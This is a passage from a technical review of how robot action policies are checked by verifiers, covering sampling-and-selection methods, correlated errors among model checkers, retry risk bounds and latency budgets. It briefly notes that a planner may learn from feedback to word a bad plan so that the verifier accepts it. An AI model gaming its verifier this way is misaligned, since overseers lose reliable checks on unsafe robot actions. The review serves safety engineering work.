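On one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics card, drawing 16 actions from OpenVLA takes about 720 milliseconds and scoring them takes another 350. With this shortcut, RoboMonkey needs about 650 milliseconds in total. A single unchecked action takes 130 milliseconds, so a checked decision still takes about five times as long. Because OpenVLA produces one small movement per decision rather than a chunk, the robot makes about 1.5 movements per second. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that the system may not suit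 tasks that need fast control.

On four real tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, such as stacking cups and putting a hammer in a basket, RoboMonkey raised the success rate from 35% with OpenVLA alone to 60%. V-GPS reached 30%. With ten trials per task, RoboMonkey succeeded in 24 of 40 trials and OpenVLA alone in 14. The improvement is probably real, but the 95% interval for its size runs from about 4 to 46 percentage points.

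One task was to put a banana in a yellow basket. OpenVLA never succeeded because it could not tell the two yellow objects apart, which is a failure of grounding. Selecting among candidates helped, so some of them must have been heading for the right object.

The gains in simulation were smaller. On SIMPLER, which imitates the WidowX arm's real surroundings, success rose by 9 percentage points to 47.5%. On ten longer tasks from LIBERO, another set of simulated household tasks, success rose from 50% to 57% after the researchers trained both models on those tasks. Success did not improve on two of the ten.

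### MG-Select

A separate verifier takes up memory and may not work on a robot or task it was not trained for. To avoid these problems, *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces MG-Select, which scores candidate actions using only the policy's own probabilities.

The simplest approach would be to choose the candidate that the policy considers most likely. However, a VLA trained on a narrow set of demonstrations often gives nearly all its probability to one action, so the samples come out almost identical. MG-Select instead compares the policy's predictions with those it makes when some of its input is missing. The software hides the instruction, the readings from the robot's joints, or both, but the model still gets the camera image. The score of a candidate is

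C = KL(Q₁‖P₁) + … + KL(Q₅‖P₅)

Here Pᵢ is the probability distribution for the i-th token when the policy has all the information, and Qᵢ is the distribution when some of it is hidden. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The robot executes the candidate with the largest total.

Suppose a token has two possible values and the policy with hidden input gives each a probability of 50%. If the full information changes this to 60/40, the divergence is 0.02. If it changes it to either 90/10 or 10/90, the divergence is 0.51. The score measures how strongly the extra information influences the policy, not whether it does so in the right direction. When a user asks for an object that is not in the scene, the instruction could push the policy towards one particular wrong object and produce a high score.

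In tests on a real Franka arm, MG-Select raised success with unfamiliar objects from 17 to 23 out of 32 trials. Success on familiar tasks rose from 36 to 46 out of 96, but for those tests the researchers had also trained the policy further on examples with hidden input. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, they measured how much each part contributed.

| Success with 100 demonstrations per task | 8 pick-and-place tasks | All 24 tasks |
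|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 17.0% | 40.2% |
| Selection only | 22.6% | 43.7% |
| Extra training only | 28.5% | 42.7% |
| Both | 31.0% | 48.1% |

Most of the gain on picking and placing came from the training, but selection contributed more across all 24 tasks. Choosing the most likely candidate from the further-trained policy scored 46.8% across all tasks, nearly as good as MG-Select.

One of Jang and colleagues' tests raises doubts about how much the score helped on SIMPLER. In it, they scored candidates by the first token alone. Each token's probabilities depend on the tokens before it, and the first token has none, so its divergence is the same for every candidate and choosing by it amounts to an arbitrary choice. On SIMPLER, this setting succeeded in 52.1% of trials, slightly more than the usual five tokens (50.3%). On RoboCasa, five tokens did better, with 48.1% against 44.1%.

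MG-Select takes less time than a large verifier. On an RTX A6000 workstation graphics card, Jang and colleagues measured 616 milliseconds per decision for the policy alone, 880 milliseconds with MG-Select choosing among four candidates, and 1,195 milliseconds with a simplified RoboMonkey that scored four candidates directly. Both methods had almost the same success rate on SIMPLER. Much of MG-Select's speed comes from processing the image and instruction once and sharing the result among all the candidates.

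### A small verifier trained on past runs

Another way to save time is to make the verifier much smaller. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 845,000 parameters, about 8,000 times fewer than RoboMonkey's. The verifier is called HDH, for "Hindsight Decision Model with History", because it learns from how earlier runs turned out.

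The researchers first let a VLA called π0.5 attempt each task on its own, 100 times per task in simulation. They recorded what the robot saw and did at each decision, along with whether the whole run succeeded. HDH learns to estimate

Q(x, U) = Pr(the task succeeds, given situation x and movement U)

on the assumption that the unassisted policy takes over after that movement. The situation includes the current images, the positions of the joints, and what happened in up to three earlier decisions.

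These labels are crude because if a robot opens a drawer perfectly and then drops the cube, every movement in the run counts as a failure. Over many runs, though, a good way of opening the drawer will appear in both successes and failures, while closing the gripper too early will appear mostly in failures. The verifier can learn from this difference without anyone labelling individual steps.

At each decision, π0.5 draws two candidates, and the robot executes the first eight commands of the one the verifier scores higher. In 600 simulated runs per method, covering four tasks, this raised the average success rate from 78.8% to 82.3%. Choosing between the two candidates at random gave 77.5%, so drawing a second candidate does not help by itself. When the verifier did not have the information about earlier decisions, the success rate was 80.3%.

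The improvement was much larger on a real Franka arm, where the verifiers learned from 150 recorded runs.

| Task (50 trials per method) | Policy alone | With HDH |
|---|---|---|
| Put a soft toy on a plate | 64% | 94% |
| Take a cube out of a drawer and close it | 38% | 52% |
| Put a strawberry in a closet and close the door | 32% | 56% |
| Average | 44.7% | 67.3% |

The overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the drawer result by itself could be. In some of the toy trials, the policy alone closed the gripper before reaching the toy, whereas with HDH the robot kept approaching.

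In simulation, the median time per decision rose from 681 to 718 milliseconds. These times include running the simulator, so the 37-millisecond increase is more informative than the totals. Drawing the second candidate added about 11 of those milliseconds. When Hsieh and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to choose between the candidates, each decision took 7.4 seconds, compared with 27.7 seconds for GPT-5. Neither achieved a higher success rate than HDH. A large general-purpose model can review a task plan while the robot waits, but at these speeds it cannot check every chunk of a continuous movement.

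Because the verifiers are small, each task needs its own. The software selects one by looking for a keyword in the instruction. The verifier never receives the instruction, so HDH cannot detect the error if someone asks for the blue toy and the robot reaches for the red one.

### Decisions that matter and differences in depth

HDH's training gives equal weight to all decisions within a run. But while an arm carries a cup through open space, the candidate actions are likely to be similar, so the choice between them hardly matters. It matters a great deal just before the arm grasps the cup or puts it down. *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a small verifier that concentrates on such moments. For each recorded decision, the policy proposes 32 candidates, and the software measures how much they differ in the policy's internal representation. Decisions whose candidates differ more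 get more weight in training.

The researchers tested whether disagreement identifies important decisions by trying different candidates from each of 500 simulated moments. The correlation between disagreement and the benefit of picking the best candidate was 0.49, which makes disagreement a useful but rough guide. In 96 trials per method on a real arm, the policy alone succeeded in 58% of trials, the same verifier without the weighting in 66%, and DiVeR in 72%.

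DiVeR's verifier takes about a millisecond, so nearly all the delay comes from generating the candidates. Generating 16 candidates took about 205 milliseconds with π0.5 and 360 with an older policy, π0.

A verifier can also fail because it cannot tell how far away things are. Two grasps that look nearly identical in a flat image may differ by a centimetre in depth, enough for one to miss. *VeriSpace* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a large verifier a depth map as well as the camera image, and has it reason in words about where the objects are and whether the movement would bring the task closer to its goal. On SIMPLER, this raised OpenVLA's success rate from 37% to 55%, compared with only 42% when the verifier had no depth information. The success rate of π0-FAST, a stronger policy, rose only from 57% to 60.5%. On six real tasks, π0-FAST's average rose from 57% to 72%.

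Zhao and colleagues also tested the earlier methods and found smaller gains than the original papers had reported. RoboMonkey improved OpenVLA by 3.5 points on SIMPLER, compared with the 9 originally reported. That is seven extra successes in 200 trials, which could easily be chance. Results from different papers are hard to compare even when the papers use the same policy and benchmark. For putting an aubergine in a basket, Jang and colleagues report 8% success with π0-FAST alone, while Zhao and colleagues report 78%. Jang and colleagues note that this task is sensitive to how the policy was trained.

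### Why averaging two good paths can produce a bad one

Instead of executing the best candidate, a robot can combine several. Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026), in *Verify, Act, Distill*, have a verifier score eight candidates and then execute their weighted average. The weight of a candidate with score s is proportional to

exp((s − best score) / (0.3 × spread of the scores))

where the spread is the standard deviation of the eight scores. A candidate one standard deviation below the best gets about 4% of the best one's weight, so the top few candidates largely determine the movement.

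Averaging works well when the candidates are slightly different versions of the same movement, because their random errors partly cancel out. It raised the success rate of a deliberately undertrained policy from 54% to 76% across 40 simulated LIBERO tasks.

Averaging can produce a path that hits an obstacle when the candidates follow different routes around it. In the kitchen-island example, suppose the best left-hand path passes 30 centimetres to the left of the island's centre, the best right-hand path passes 30 centimetres to the right, and both clear the island. If they have equal scores and the other candidates have negligible weight, their average goes straight into the middle of the island. If the right-hand path scores half a standard deviation lower, the average passes about 20 centimetres to the left of the centre, which may still be too close.

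The verifier would not prevent this collision, because it scores the eight candidates, not the average that the robot executes. A safer design would group the candidates by route and average only within the best group. It could also test the result for collisions. Choosing a single candidate avoids the problem, provided the candidate is valid.

RoboMonkey picks a single candidate but can have a similar problem when it fits its bell curve. Suppose half of the first samples move the gripper one centimetre left and half move it one centimetre right to get round an obstacle. The curve then peaks in the middle, and about 38% of the new candidates lie within half a centimetre of straight ahead, where the policy proposed nothing. The verifier has to reject all of these. The majority vote does at least prevent the half-open gripper that averaging "open" and "closed" would produce.

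Hiratsuka and colleagues also use the averaged movements from successful runs to train the policy. With ten practice runs per task, the policy succeeded 71% of the time with a single candidate and no verifier. This keeps most of the improvement without the extra delay, but it also removes the check that could catch the policy's remaining mistakes.

### Comparing the delays

| Method | Candidates | Policy alone | With selection | Graphics card |
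|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMonkey | 16 | 130 ms | 650 ms | H100 |
| RoboMonkey, simplified | 4 | 616 ms | 1,195 ms | RTX A6000 |
| MG-Select | 4 | 616 ms | 880 ms | RTX A6000 |
| HDH (includes the simulator) | 2 | 681 ms | 718 ms | H100 |
| GPT-6 Astra as verifier (includes the simulator) | 2 | 681 ms | 7,403 ms | H100 and online service |
| DiVeR with π0.5 | 16 | – | about 205 ms | RTX A6000 |

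The rows come from different policies and computers, so only the increase within a row fairly measures how much time a method adds. The amount of movement per decision also differs. RoboMonkey takes 650 milliseconds to produce one small step with OpenVLA. On Hsieh and colleagues' real robot, each decision produces eight commands, which run at 15 per second and last about half a second. The robot can request the next set before it finishes the current one.

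### Task success and hallucinated actions

All six studies measure how often the robot completes its task. This success rate is related to how often the robot attempts something invalid or dangerous, but one can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose a policy fails in 50 out of 100 runs, 45 times by missing the object and 5 times by hitting something. A verifier that prevents 25 of the misses but adds 3 collisions raises success from 50% to 72% and makes the robot more dangerous. Even a successful run can include an unsafe action, such as knocking over a glass on the way to the plate.

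The studies provide some indirect evidence about safety. Kwok and colleagues observed that OpenVLA often collided with the wall when moving an aubergine towards the basket, a task on which RoboMonkey raised success by 19 points. In Hsieh and colleagues' real-robot experiment, the operators recorded failed runs and human interventions separately, but HDH's training treated both as failures, and the published results give only the success rates. A separate count of interventions with and without the verifier would have given a first indication of whether it made the robot safer.

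The training labels can also reward the wrong action. RoboMonkey, VeriSpace and *Verify, Act, Distill* all train their verifiers to prefer actions close to a recorded one. If the expert went left round a kitchen island, a path straight into it is closer to the expert's than an equally valid path to the right. If the recordings contain both routes equally often, the straight path wins half of its comparisons with each route, so the labels don't clearly teach the verifier to avoid the island. HDH and DiVeR learn from the outcomes of whole runs, so they can learn to avoid a collision if it caused failures in their training data.

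These results also don't cover instructions that don't fit the scene. The test tasks involved objects that were present, so a robot that always acts was never at a disadvantage. *HEAL* found that language-model planners invented far more objects when the scene contained nothing the task needed. Researchers could test motion policies in a similar way by removing the requested object and counting how often the robot still reached for something.

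### Setting a minimum score

A selection method that cannot refuse would fail that test, and none of the six can refuse. Hiratsuka and colleagues mention another method, BOKBO, that can reject the whole set instead of selecting a candidate.

Adding a minimum score to an existing verifier is difficult. RoboMonkey's training depends only on the difference between two scores for the same scene. Adding 5 to every score in one scene would not affect training, so a score of 2 can mean a good action in one scene and a bad one in another. VeriSpace trains its scores in the same way. The weights in *Verify, Act, Distill* always add up to one, even if all eight candidates are bad.

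HDH's score is more suitable because it estimates the probability of success. But a fixed minimum would still treat easy and hard tasks differently. The policy alone completed the strawberry task in 32% of trials, so a minimum of 0.5 might stop the robot for most of that task, even if its movements were sensible. The researchers would also need to check that a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 50% chance of success.

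One alternative is to set the minimum for each task from successful runs, for example at the value that only 5% of their decisions fall below. Hsieh and colleagues' robot makes about 19 decisions in ten seconds of movement, so if refusals were independent, 62% of successful ten-second runs would include at least one. Neighbouring decisions are similar, so the real share would probably be lower, but the robot would still stop too often.

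KnowNo avoids this problem by calibrating on whole tasks, and the same idea could work here. The software would record the lowest score in each successful run and set the minimum acceptable score so that only 5% of those runs fall below it. This would limit how often the robot refuses when it is doing well. To measure how many hallucinated actions still get through, researchers would also have to run the verifier on scenes where every candidate is wrong.

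## When do several models miss the same mistake?

Adding a checker helps only if it catches mistakes that the others miss. Suppose three models examine a bad plan, each has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting it, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the plan gets through when exactly two of the models are wrong or when all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

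Now suppose that 5% of bad plans fool all three models at once, perhaps because a shadow looks like a screw. Each model still accepts 10% of bad plans overall, so its error rate p on the other 95% must satisfy

0.05 + 0.95p = 0.10, which gives p ≈ 5.3%.

On those plans, the majority is wrong 3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.8% of the time. The total is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 5.8%,

about twice the figure for independent errors. Testing each model separately would not reveal the difference, because each one is exactly as accurate as before.

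| Rule for accepting a plan | Bad plans accepted, independent errors | Bad plans accepted, 5% fool every model |
|---|---|---|
| One model decides | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| All three must accept | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Adding more models cannot bring the right-hand column below 5%. Requiring all three models to accept a plan also blocks more good plans. If each model independently rejects 10% of good plans, together they block 27%.

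Models can miss the same mistake when they share weights, training data, inputs or a prompt. Samples from one checkpoint (a single set of trained weights) share its gaps in knowledge, whatever the random seed. Models from different companies learn from overlapping data, so they may all mistake a round metal dot on a battery cover for a screw. If they look at the same camera image, glare can hide the same part from all of them. If they instead read the same faulty detection, they all start from a part that isn't there, however well they reason. A prompt that leaves out a fact, such as that a cup is full, can mislead every model that receives it.

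### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Some systems use only two versions and treat disagreement as an alarm, so they miss a mistake that both versions make. On the Airbus A310, the flap controls disconnect if two programs' outputs differ by too much for too long. A Swedish railway system turns its signals red when its two programs disagree.

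*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two US universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million more tests and compared its 241 outputs per test with those of a trusted reference program.

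The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed together.

Programs from both universities shared the same faults, so common teaching does not explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line.

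The published counts imply that voting would still have cut the average number of failures per million tests from about 700 for a single program to about 37 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed about once, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of more than 30.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. They also objected to the use of classroom programmers and the small acceptance test, and claimed that their own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had never tested for statistical independence and had also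 used students in their experiments. A later study with 20 programs, led by NASA and including one of the critics, tested for independence and reached the same conclusion as the 1986 experiment.

Another objection, which matters more for robots, concerns how Knight and Leveson counted failures. They counted a group as failed whenever most of its members were wrong, even if their wrong outputs differed. One critic replied that such a group gives no wrong answer, because no output has a majority. The objection is fair when models vote on complete plans, since three different bad plans can lead to abstention. It doesn't apply when models only accept or reject a plan, because two wrong acceptances always agree.

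In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake, which appeared in all three languages, was to compute the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

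Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Of the possible groups of three, 68% never failed. The others failed on an average of about 416 tests, close to the 419 on which programs written in each language failed together. Voting therefore seems to have removed most of the individual mistakes and left the shared one.

### How often language models make the same mistake

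Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared the real benefit of voting with the benefit that independence would bring:

effectiveness = actual gain from voting / gain expected with independent errors

In one study, twelve language models wrote programs for 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs scored 0.43 on average, so voting delivered less than half of the expected gain. Groups of five scored 0.44. The opening example with three checkers and a 5% shared failure rate scores 0.59.

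Groups of three programs from one model scored 0.27, compared with 0.44 for groups that mixed models. Varying the prompt made little difference. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. If the same is true of robot planners, their checkers will tend to fail together in unusual scenes, where hallucinated actions are most likely.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared many more models by using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Random choice would give 33% and 13%, respectively. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that mixing models may help less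 as they improve.

Models agree on wrong answers partly because some questions have a tempting wrong answer, which people also tend to choose. Shared errors affect a vote in the same way whatever their cause. Agreement was especially strong in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions.

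Forecasts provide weaker evidence, because two forecasters can make the same error without sharing a false belief. If both give an event a 50% chance, they will be wrong by the same amount whatever happens. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters.

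Results for vision-language models, which are closer to what a robot uses, are mixed. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models from eight families on questions about images and found that together they were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the majority was wrong but the best model was right. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents selected cases in which three separately trained models confidently gave the same wrong answer without using the image. By contrast, *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on college-level questions with images, errors were strongly correlated within an architecture but weakly correlated between architectures.

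Voting can also work well for detecting hallucinations. In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), several vision-language models each marked the invented parts of a text about an image, and a majority vote decided whether each character counted as invented. The method came first in three of the four languages in a competition. The models were trained specifically for this task, and VeGAS's verifier also needed training before it improved on the planner.

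None of these measurements involved a robot. The closest evidence, which is indirect, is that the battery system's accuracy with six samples is far below what independent errors and a perfect verifier would give. The quiz results do not translate directly to robots, because a model can choose among several wrong answers in a quiz, while a verifier that sees a bad plan can err only by accepting it. The useful measurement for a robot is how often two verifiers accept the same bad plan.

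A test with 1,000 bad plans could detect a large overlap between two verifiers' mistakes. If each verifier accepts 10% of the plans, both would be expected to accept about 10 of the same plans if their errors are independent. That number rises to about 53 if a shared failure makes both accept 5% of the plans and their other errors are independent. Running each verifier several times on each plan would help, because its verdict may vary. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses repeated runs on a science quiz, comparing five answers from one model with five from another.

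Such tests become impractical when errors are very rare. If two verifiers each accept one bad plan in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both should accept the same bad plan only once in a million bad plans. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail.

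### Models as judges of similar models

Shared errors also cause a model to overrate similar models when it grades their answers. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers as the answer key for all the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it counted a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

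Each judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked correct answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A weak verifier on a robot could therefore block good plans from a stronger planner as well as accept bad ones.

The judges in this test did not read the other models' reasoning, so the result measures shared mistakes rather than a preference for familiar writing. Other researchers have reported that models favour their own output, which could make a verifier more likely to miss a mistake when it reads the planner's explanation. The battery system's verifier partly avoids this bias by working out its own answer first. But it is the same model as the planner, so it may well make the same mistake.

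### Trying again after a rejection

Besides asking more verifiers about one plan, a system can show one verifier up to q plans in turn until it accepts one. Soh and Lim show that the chance of carrying out a bad plan is then at most

q × e,

where e is the highest chance that the verifier accepts a bad plan on any one try. Each try adds at most e to the total risk. The tries need not be independent, but the limit e must hold for every bad plan and after any series of earlier rejections.

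If a share v of the proposals is valid and the verifier accepts a share c of the valid ones, the chance of abstaining is at most

(1 − v × c)^q.

Suppose the designers allow a 5% risk of carrying out a bad plan and e is 1%. The bound then certifies five tries, because 5 × 1% = 5%. If 30% of proposals are valid and the verifier accepts 90% of those, the chance of abstaining is at most

(1 − 0.3 × 0.9)⁵ = 0.73⁵ ≈ 21%.

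A sixth try would reduce abstention to about 15%, but the risk bound would rise to 6%, above the limit.

This bound allows for the worst case. The table shows the actual risk if the verifier accepts exactly 1% of bad plans and 90% of good ones on every try.

| Maximum tries | 30% of proposals valid | 1% valid | None valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 17% | 18% |
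| 100 | 2.5% | 45% | 63% |

When good plans are common, the verifier usually accepts one before it makes a mistake, so allowing more tries adds little risk. More tries are dangerous when the robot cannot carry out the request. With the missing washing machine, for example, every plan is bad, and each retry gives the verifier another chance to accept the shower. On such requests, a system that retries until its verifier accepts a plan will eventually carry out a bad one, even if the verifier is right 99% of the time.

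The verifier's average error rate is not enough to set the limit on tries. A verifier might accept 1% of bad plans in a test because it catches nearly every kind of mistake but always misses one kind. If the planner often makes that mistake, perhaps because both models learned from similar data, the real risk is far higher than q × 1%. Rejections can make this worse by removing the bad plans that the verifier recognises and leaving the ones it misses.

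### Why feedback helps more than blind retries

A blind retry draws another proposal from the same source, so the share of valid proposals stays the same. Feedback can raise that share by ruling out many bad plans at once. If an early collision test shows that an arm cannot reach a screw from the left, the planner can drop every plan that starts on that side. When a check removes a share b of all proposals and keeps every valid one, the new valid share is

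v / (1 − b).

In the example above, 30% of proposals are valid and 70% are bad. Removing half of the bad ones (b = 35%) raises the valid share to 0.30 / 0.65 ≈ 46%. With five tries, the limit on abstention falls from 21% to about 7%, and the risk bound stays at 5%.

Feedback helps more on longer tasks. If each step of a 20-step plan has an 80% chance of being right, only about 1.2% of complete plans are valid, and getting abstention below 10% takes about 220 blind tries. If feedback doubled the valid share after every rejection, eight tries would be enough. With e at 1%, eight tries carry a risk of at most 8%, whereas the bound for 220 tries exceeds 100% and so gives no guarantee. Soh and Lim prove that the number of tries needed grows exponentially with task length when the tries are blind, but only linearly when each round multiplies the valid share.

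Real feedback may not double anything. Its value depends on how much information it gives the planner, so "no washing machine detected" helps more than "rejected". If no valid plan exists, feedback cannot produce one, and the system should stop and tell the user. A planner may also learn from feedback to word a bad plan so that the verifier accepts it. The bound holds only if e stays low for these revised plans too, which the system's designers would have to test. Another option is to check the robot's progress after each part of a long task and replan from there, so the planner never has to get all 20 steps right at once.

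### Making the checkers fail differently

Knight and Leveson advise against relying on chance to make programs different. Hardware designers look for failures that could affect several components at once and then change the design to prevent them. A robot's designers could do the same by listing what each checker depends on.

The easiest change is to use models from different families. In the coding experiment, this raised the effectiveness of voting from 0.27 to 0.44, but some combinations were much better than others. Nogueira and colleagues scored the overlap between pairs of models on a scale where zero means independence. Their least correlated pair scored 0.80, and a pair of weaker models scored 2.40. Because models from different companies can still make the same errors, a designer should choose models by measuring which bad plans they accept.

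The way votes are counted also affects accuracy. Bugaud took a vote within each model family and then between families, so that several closely related models could not outvote the rest. On questions that an ordinary majority vote got wrong but the best model got right, this raised accuracy by 18 to 26 percentage points. Weak models can still outvote a strong one, as they did on Colombian law, so a mixed group may do worse than its best member.

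A second sensor helps when the first one's data is misleading. A shadow can look like a screw to every model given the same colour picture, but a depth camera would measure a flat surface there. A depth map estimated from the colour picture could repeat the mistake.

Often, though, the picture already contains enough information. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) looked inside two vision-language models for evidence of objects and their properties, such as colour or material. They estimate that in 84% of one model's errors and 70% of the other's, the model had encoded the evidence it needed but failed to use it. A second camera probably wouldn't help much with such errors, but a separate object detector or a different model might help more, because it would process the picture differently.

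Physics simulation calculates movements from shapes and forces, so it can catch a collision that every language model misses. But it depends on its description of the scene. If the simulator builds its bench from the faulty detector's list, the bench will include the invented screw, and the simulated arm may remove it without any trouble. A simulation also won't flag an arm that smoothly fetches the wrong part.

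Deterministic checks give the same answer every time, so resubmitting an identical bad plan won't get it through. The value of e is zero for mistakes the rules cover, provided the code and its inputs are correct, and 100% for mistakes they don't cover. A planner that keeps trying may eventually make a mistake that the rules don't cover. The people who write the rules can have blind spots too. Knight and Leveson cite an experiment with eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind shared failures. They suggest that people who design tests may overlook the same cases as the programmers. Someone outside the planner's development team may therefore be better placed to write the rules.

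For the battery bench, a useful combination might be a depth camera to confirm that each screw exists, a collision test for the arm's path, and a model from another family to compare the plan with the operator's request. Each would check something that more samples from the planner might all miss. It would still be unsafe to estimate their combined error rate by multiplying the separate rates without testing them together, because a badly placed part could hide a screw from both cameras and give the collision test wrong information about the bench.

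## How much time can a check take, and what should the robot do when time runs out?

Every extra check on the battery bench takes time, and the result is useful only while it still matches the state of the bench. The time budget is the longest delay between observation and action after which the action is still valid and safe. It depends on how fast the robot is moving, how quickly the scene changes and what the robot can do while it waits.

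### Adding up the delay

Before a moving robot can react to something new, it has to take a picture, propose an action, check it and send the command to the motors. If the right reaction is to stop, it also has to brake. The distance it covers is

distance = v × (sensing + proposal + check + transmission) + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed and a is how hard it can brake.

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 0.3 metres during a 0.2-second check. If sensing, proposal and transmission together take another 0.22 seconds, and the robot brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, it travels 0.63 metres before braking and 0.45 metres while braking, or 1.08 metres in total. If its cameras reliably detect obstacles 1.2 metres ahead, the robot can complete the check and still stop 12 centimetres short of an obstacle.

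A 0.65-second check would take too long, because the robot would need 1.76 metres. It could use this check if it slowed to 1.1 metres per second. For a seven-second check, it would have to slow to 0.17 metres per second.

A stationary arm can wait 30 seconds for an answer if the scene does not change. How long it can wait depends on how long the observation used for the decision stays accurate.

In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), Black, Galliker and Levine measured what takes up time before any check. They ran the VLA π0.5 on a separate workstation connected to the robot by cable.

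| Step | Fixed robot | Mobile robot |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 97 ms | 97 ms |
| Network | 7 ms | 21 ms |
| Resizing images | 1 ms | 11 ms |
| Other | 3 ms | 10 ms |
| Total | 109 ms | 139 ms |

The model took the same time in both cases, but the mobile robot's smaller computer and slower connection added 30 milliseconds. Published delays can also leave out part of the total time. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026), for example, excludes the time the robot takes to obtain an observation.

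A designer should plan for slow answers as well as typical ones. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) measured how long language models took to handle commands for a humanoid robot, including reading its sensors. The table combines their results with those of Hsieh and colleagues, whose times cover the motion policy, the verifier and the simulator.

| Model | Task | Typical (median) time | One in 20 takes longer than |
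|---|---|---|---|
| HDH | Choosing a movement | 0.72 s | 0.80 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | Choosing a movement | 7.4 s | 10.3 s |
| GPT-5 | Choosing a movement | 27.7 s | 46.9 s |
| Qwen3 8B, run locally | Handling a command | 1.3 s | 1.7 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Handling a command | 4.9 s | 9.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Handling a command | 5.9 s | 8.5 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | Handling a command | 4.4 s | 13.0 s |

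GPT-4o-mini was typically faster than Gemini, but its slow answers took much longer than Gemini's. A robot that allowed it five seconds to answer would run out of time on many commands. The local model was fast and predictable, but it broke the safety rules 156 times in 500 commands, compared with 19 times for GPT-4o-mini, 4 for Claude and none for Gemini.

One rule in this test required the robot to stop moving within half a second of losing its camera. Every model typically took more than a second to answer. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that fixed code on the robot should enforce rules like this one, leaving the language model to make decisions at the pace of a conversation.

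### When an approval goes stale

An approval is stale if the scene has changed since the picture it was based on. Suppose an operator spends 30 seconds studying a plan and correctly approves it, but a colleague has moved the battery in the meantime. The arm will now reach for a screw that is no longer there.

If someone disturbs the bench at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance of a change during a wait of t seconds is

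1 − e^(−t/600).

This gives about 5% for a 30-second wait and 39% for five minutes. The five-minute figure matters if requests have to queue for a free operator, as they did during the San Francisco blackout.

To fix this, the software can check the action's preconditions again just before the robot moves. For the screw, it could take a new picture and confirm that the screw is within a few millimetres of the approved position, that the path is clear and that no hand is near the arm. If this takes 50 milliseconds, the robot's view of the bench is 50 milliseconds old when the arm starts, instead of 30 seconds. The operator's slower judgement that this is the right screw to remove remains valid as long as those conditions hold.

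The final check has to be fast. LEASH's commit gate is in the right place, just before the gripper opens, but each call takes 20 seconds, so its answer can be out of date by the time it arrives. Fixed code is usually better here. Because it can detect only the changes its designers listed, the approval should also expire after a set time.

Information in a language model's conversation history can also go out of date. In four of five long sessions, after a disconnected camera had come back on, GPT-4o-mini kept refusing commands as if it were still off, for up to eight commands in a row. This did not happen when Bajrami and colleagues shortened the history the model received. GPT-4o-mini also made the opposite mistake, ordering the robot to move without rechecking whether its battery was nearly empty. The final check should therefore read the sensors directly rather than rely on the model's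 history.

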